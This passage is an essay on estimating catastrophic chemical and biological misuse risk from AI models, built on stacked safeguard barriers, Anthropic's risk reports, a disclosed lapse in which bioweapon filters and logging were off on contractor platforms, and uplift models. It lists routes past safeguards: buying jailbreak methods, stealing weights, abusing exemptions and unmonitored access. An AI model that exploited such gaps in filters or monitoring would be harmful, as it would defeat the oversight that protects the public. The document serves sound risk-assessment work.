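1. Before any results come in, write down the highest risk that would be tolerable.
2. Assume that the actor has both capability and materials, and estimate the risk. If it is tolerable even then, stop.
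3. Otherwise restore one barrier, replacing the assumption that it always fails with the upper limit of its tested failure rate.
4. Record what would void that barrier and how anyone would find out.
5. Compare the new estimate with the tolerable level, and repeat until it is low enough or no tested barriers remain.

The assessor should first restore the barrier with the best evidence, even if restoring another would lower the estimate more. The assessor can multiply the barriers' failure rates if each rate is for actors who have already got past the earlier barriers. Otherwise, the assessor should use the Fréchet upper bound, which is the smallest of the rates.

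Few assessments of catastrophic misuse will end at the second step, because that requires either that the outcome be limited or that almost nobody be willing to try. Some can end after one barrier. For example, Anthropic argues that its weaker models add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker has full access to them, because the models can't help much. The argument doesn't depend on filters or on who has materials.

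If the assessor runs out of tested barriers, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or pay for a test of another barrier.

### The two graduates

The team in the running example has one restricted input and its own copy of a model without safeguards. Suppose that one such team attempts an attack every five years, that a team with both capability and materials succeeds a quarter of the time, and that the developer will tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. All these figures are invented.

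| What the assessor counts | Evidence | Annual likelihood | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers | None needed | 1 in 20 | |
| Limited capability | At most 10% of teams with the model have the capability | 1 in 200 | A stronger version, or a better way of using the model |
| The licensed site's control of its stock | At most 5% of insiders with AI help get the input out | 1 in 4,000 | New staff rules, or a failed test |
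| Filters on the developer's own servers | At most 10% of teams get lasting help past them | 1 in 14,000 | Any route to the model without filters |

The chance of success already allows for a suspicious employer or an alert doctor, so treating them as separate barriers would count them twice.

If the developer published the model's weights, it could not count the last barrier, and the resulting bound of 1 in 4,000 would be above the tolerable level. On this evidence, it should offer the model only through its own servers.

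Filters do not reduce the team's capability to zero. The 90% of teams that fail to get past them still have the internet. If 2% of teams would have the capability with the internet alone, the share with the capability is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%, compared with 10% if the model had no filters. Without the model, the likelihood would be 1 in 20,000, so even the filtered model adds some risk.

### What a high bound leaves open

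The 1 in 20 in the first row would be the same for any model, however weak, because the assessor assumed the capability instead of measuring it. A high figure at that stage reflects the attackers and the hazard. Only a comparison with and without the model shows what the model adds. In the example, 10% of teams have the capability with the unfiltered model and 2% without it, so most of the capability comes from the model. If 9% had it without the model, the bound would be just as high, but nearly all of the capability would exist anyway.

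A high bound can also come from too little testing. If testers had tried only three times to get the input past the site's controls, and the controls had stopped them each time, the upper limit on the controls' failure rate would be 63% instead of 5%, and the estimate would rise from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 300. The model would be no more dangerous, but the developer would need a better test and might reasonably keep the model restricted until it had one.

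### Anthropic's rating for known weapons

Anthropic's reports on its own models show how this kind of reasoning works in practice and how it went wrong. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and deploy them. Anthropic says the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

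In February 2026 Anthropic thought its stronger models might have reached CB-1, though it was very uncertain. It rated their contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", mainly because of the filters on those models. It expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so an attacker would have to bypass the filters for that long without making the answers much worse.

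The report listed eight ways an attacker might get that help and published seven, including using a method already on the open internet, buying one privately, abusing a customer's exemption and stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had not found any effective, publicly known method in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its paid testers found. It considered the other routes less likely.

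For the route in which an attacker buys a method privately, Anthropic relied on several conditions having to coincide. The seller's customers would all have to keep the method secret from Anthropic, and the attacker would have to be one of those customers and accept the risk of being caught. This argument is sound for that route but does not cover the others.

### The route that was missing

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that its biological filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated about 133 million exchanges.

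Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging used to flag suspicious conversations for review, so the usual monitoring could not reveal the problem.

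Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers.
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

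That conclusion is plausible. At Righetti's rate for people with biology doctorates, 50,000 people would make about 0.015 attempts a year, or one every 67 years, and most contractors presumably have less training. But an attacker might have taken the job to get access, and the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised. Misuse would also have been easiest to hide among the exercises, where harmful requests were part of the work. Finding no clear misuse in 30 exercise transcripts is consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of all the exercise transcripts.

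The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its February report. The company also thinks it more likely that it has missed similar problems. Webull reports that the August document also rates the current risk from known weapons as low.

An attacker needs only one route to work, but every event on that route must happen. If seven known routes each have an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 7%. If an unlisted eighth route has a 50% chance of working, the true figure is about 53%. Reducing each known route's chance to 0.1% would only lower that figure to about 50%.

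Before counting filters as a barrier, an assessor should therefore list everyone who can use the model, including employees, contractors, testers and customers, and check that the filters work for each group. In February Anthropic described regular tests in which it sent identical requests through its own service and two cloud providers to check that the filters blocked the same content on each. These tests did not catch the gap on the contractor platforms.

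In April, an outside tip revealed a second problem. A few contractors had obtained a login key and used models that were not part of their work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking filters for biology. The company cut off this access the day it confirmed the tip.

### CB-2 and the change in its wording

The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic expects the attackers to be better funded and to have expert help. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives the earlier definition. A model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" such groups create or obtain these weapons and deploy them. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* gives the newer definition, from version 3.3 of the company's policy, which requires a model to be able to "functionally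 substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons.

According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A model that significantly helps them would seem to meet the old one.

One argument for the new wording is that almost any good model speeds up research by summarising papers and suggesting ideas, so "significantly help" could eventually cover every model without showing which ones make a new weapon feasible. Substituting for a rare expert is closer to the event that assessors fear, and easier to test against real experts.

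The new wording also treats expertise as the main barrier. If a model mainly helped a group get materials or deploy a weapon, it could increase the risk without reaching the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) worries about this narrower focus. The post accepts that developers sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but argues that they should be much more reluctant to change a threshold when a model is about to cross it. A developer could ease this concern by reporting results against both the old and new definitions for a few releases.

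#### Three unlikely steps

For new weapons, Anthropic's assessment does rely on several events having to occur in sequence. In February it wrote that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt, successful development of the weapon, and its deliberate or accidental use. It considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely, and rated the risk as low with substantial uncertainty.

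The August report added numbers, according to thezvi. Anthropic put the chance that a given actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Its overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three low figures together, and then the three high figures, gives exactly this range if there are ten such actors.

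The first step may already have happened, because Anthropic cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. If one actor is already making an attempt, the chance of a catastrophe from that actor alone is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. At the high end, that actor would carry as much risk as Anthropic estimates for all the actors together. The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps, so the middle range could go out of date with each new model.

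#### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, although it treats the model as having reached CB-1. Outside reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

Much of the case rested on the judgement of a few specialists, perhaps fewer than ten in all and only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while human participants had up to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

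Anthropic let outside organisations assess some other risks using a near-final version of the model, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers thought it should have, since so much depended on private judgement. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how, more widely, outside evaluators' access varies between developers, companies often decide what they may test, and nothing obliges a developer to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses.

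Anthropic's September report on attempted misuse, published after the August Risk Report, includes only one case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. This is reassuring about the strongest models only to the extent that Anthropic's monitoring covers the people who use them, and the contractor gap shows that this monitoring once missed a large group.

### Estimating the risk that safeguards leave

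*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much safeguards lower the risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

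Their calculation, called an uplift model, treats safeguards as a cost in time. It has three main ingredients:

- a curve showing a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time;
- the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend;
- a curve showing how many harmful requests people can get answered after a given time spent trying to evade the safeguards.

The developer gets the last curve from paid testers, who should be more competent than the average novice, and the others from expert judgement. It first estimates the existing risk without the assistant, then the risk with the assistant but no safeguards. It then works out how much the time lost to safeguards reduces the second risk. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the existing risk.

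Here is a simplified version for 1,000 people who make an attempt, with invented figures:

| Time they will spend | People | Success without the assistant | With no safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 700 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 200 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Twelve months | 100 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes | | 7 | 37 | 14 |

The unprotected assistant adds 30 successes and the protected one adds 7. In this example, the safeguards remove all the benefit for people who give up after a month, and slow down the persistent ones. If most would-be attackers were persistent, the same safeguards would achieve much less.

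Clymer and colleagues define the success curve to cover the whole attempt, including the time needed to get materials. Results from a laboratory trial that supplies the materials would therefore make the curve too high.

Clymer and colleagues also expect the developer not to release an assistant whose estimated risk is above a set threshold. After release, the developer should keep testing and, if the risk is heading towards the threshold, strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches it. They allow one month for this as a placeholder, and they require the risk estimate to cover what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working during that month.

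As a rough guide to how much speed matters, suppose that attempts are spread evenly over a year and that each attempt's chance of success depends only on the safeguards in place that month. One month without safeguards would raise the expected successes from 14 to about 16. Eleven months would raise them to about 35, nearly as many as with no safeguards all year.

The month starts only when someone notices the problem. Clymer and colleagues include separate claims that the safeguards stay in place throughout deployment and that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. The contractor gap made the equivalent assumption false for one group of users, so a calculation based on Anthropic's tests of its filters would have been wrong for them. An assessor should have direct evidence for these claims, such as results from regular test requests sent through every route, before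 relying on the numbers.

### The EU's safety margin

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has signed it. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must develop scenarios for each serious risk they identify and define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do.

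When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the sources of risk may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before;
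- the safeguards may fail, including because someone gets round them or turns them off.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is relevant to the last two. Its filters were off for one group of users, and the company later raised a rating it had already published. A larger margin in its next assessment would be a reasonable response to both.

The Code does not set a size for the margin. In the running example, the estimate of 1 in 14,000 is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would exceed the limit if more than a quarter of teams got past the filters instead of a tenth. A developer that thought this possible should not treat the estimate as acceptable. Assuming that everyone has materials would not replace the margin, because the assumption covers a different uncertainty. But combining both with cautious figures for everything else can make the estimate far higher than anyone intended, so the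 assessor should record which uncertainty each allowance covers.

The European Commission is also paying a consortium that includes SecureBio to monitor how AI might widen access to these weapons. Over three years, SecureBio will supply biological tests and check their quality.

### The cost of caution

Filters that block biologists' questions can slow the development of vaccines and treatments. A simple comparison is whether the expected loss that a safeguard prevents is greater than what it costs. If it lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cost L, it is worth having when:

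Δp × L > annual cost of the safeguard

For L, Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion (range $10 trillion to $22 trillion). Suppose that filters cost researchers $500 million a year in lost time, an invented figure. The filters would be worth having if they lowered the annual probability of a disaster on that scale by more than 1 in 32,000. The main argument for accepting considerable inconvenience is that even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic is worth billions of dollars.

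The answer depends heavily on whether the assessor uses an upper bound or a best estimate. In the running example, filters lower the annual likelihood from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 14,000. If the attack were as costly as COVID-19, that reduction would be worth about $2.9 billion a year, far more than the filters' $500 million cost. But those likelihoods are calculated from the cautious end of every range. If the best estimates were a tenth as high, the benefit would be about $290 million, and the filters would cost more than they saved. If the assessor instead assumed that every team had the materials, the benefit would appear to be $58 billion.

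An upper bound is therefore a good reason to restrict a model temporarily while tests continue, because the developer can lift the restriction later but nobody can undo an attack. A permanent restriction needs a best estimate that includes the harm from delayed research. That harm can include deaths, for example if a vaccine arrives late. These deaths are harder to see than those from an attack, because nobody can name the people who would have lived if a project had not been cancelled or slowed.

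Developers can sometimes block fewer harmless requests without giving up much protection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biological filter after consulting experts, then retrained the filter on new examples. The filter now blocks many fewer harmless requests, while still generally catching harmful ones and sensitive research that could be misused. Some protection may still have been lost, so a developer that changes a filter this way should repeat the tests that justified counting it as a barrier. Developers can also exempt vetted scientists, but they should add each exempted group to the list of routes to the model.
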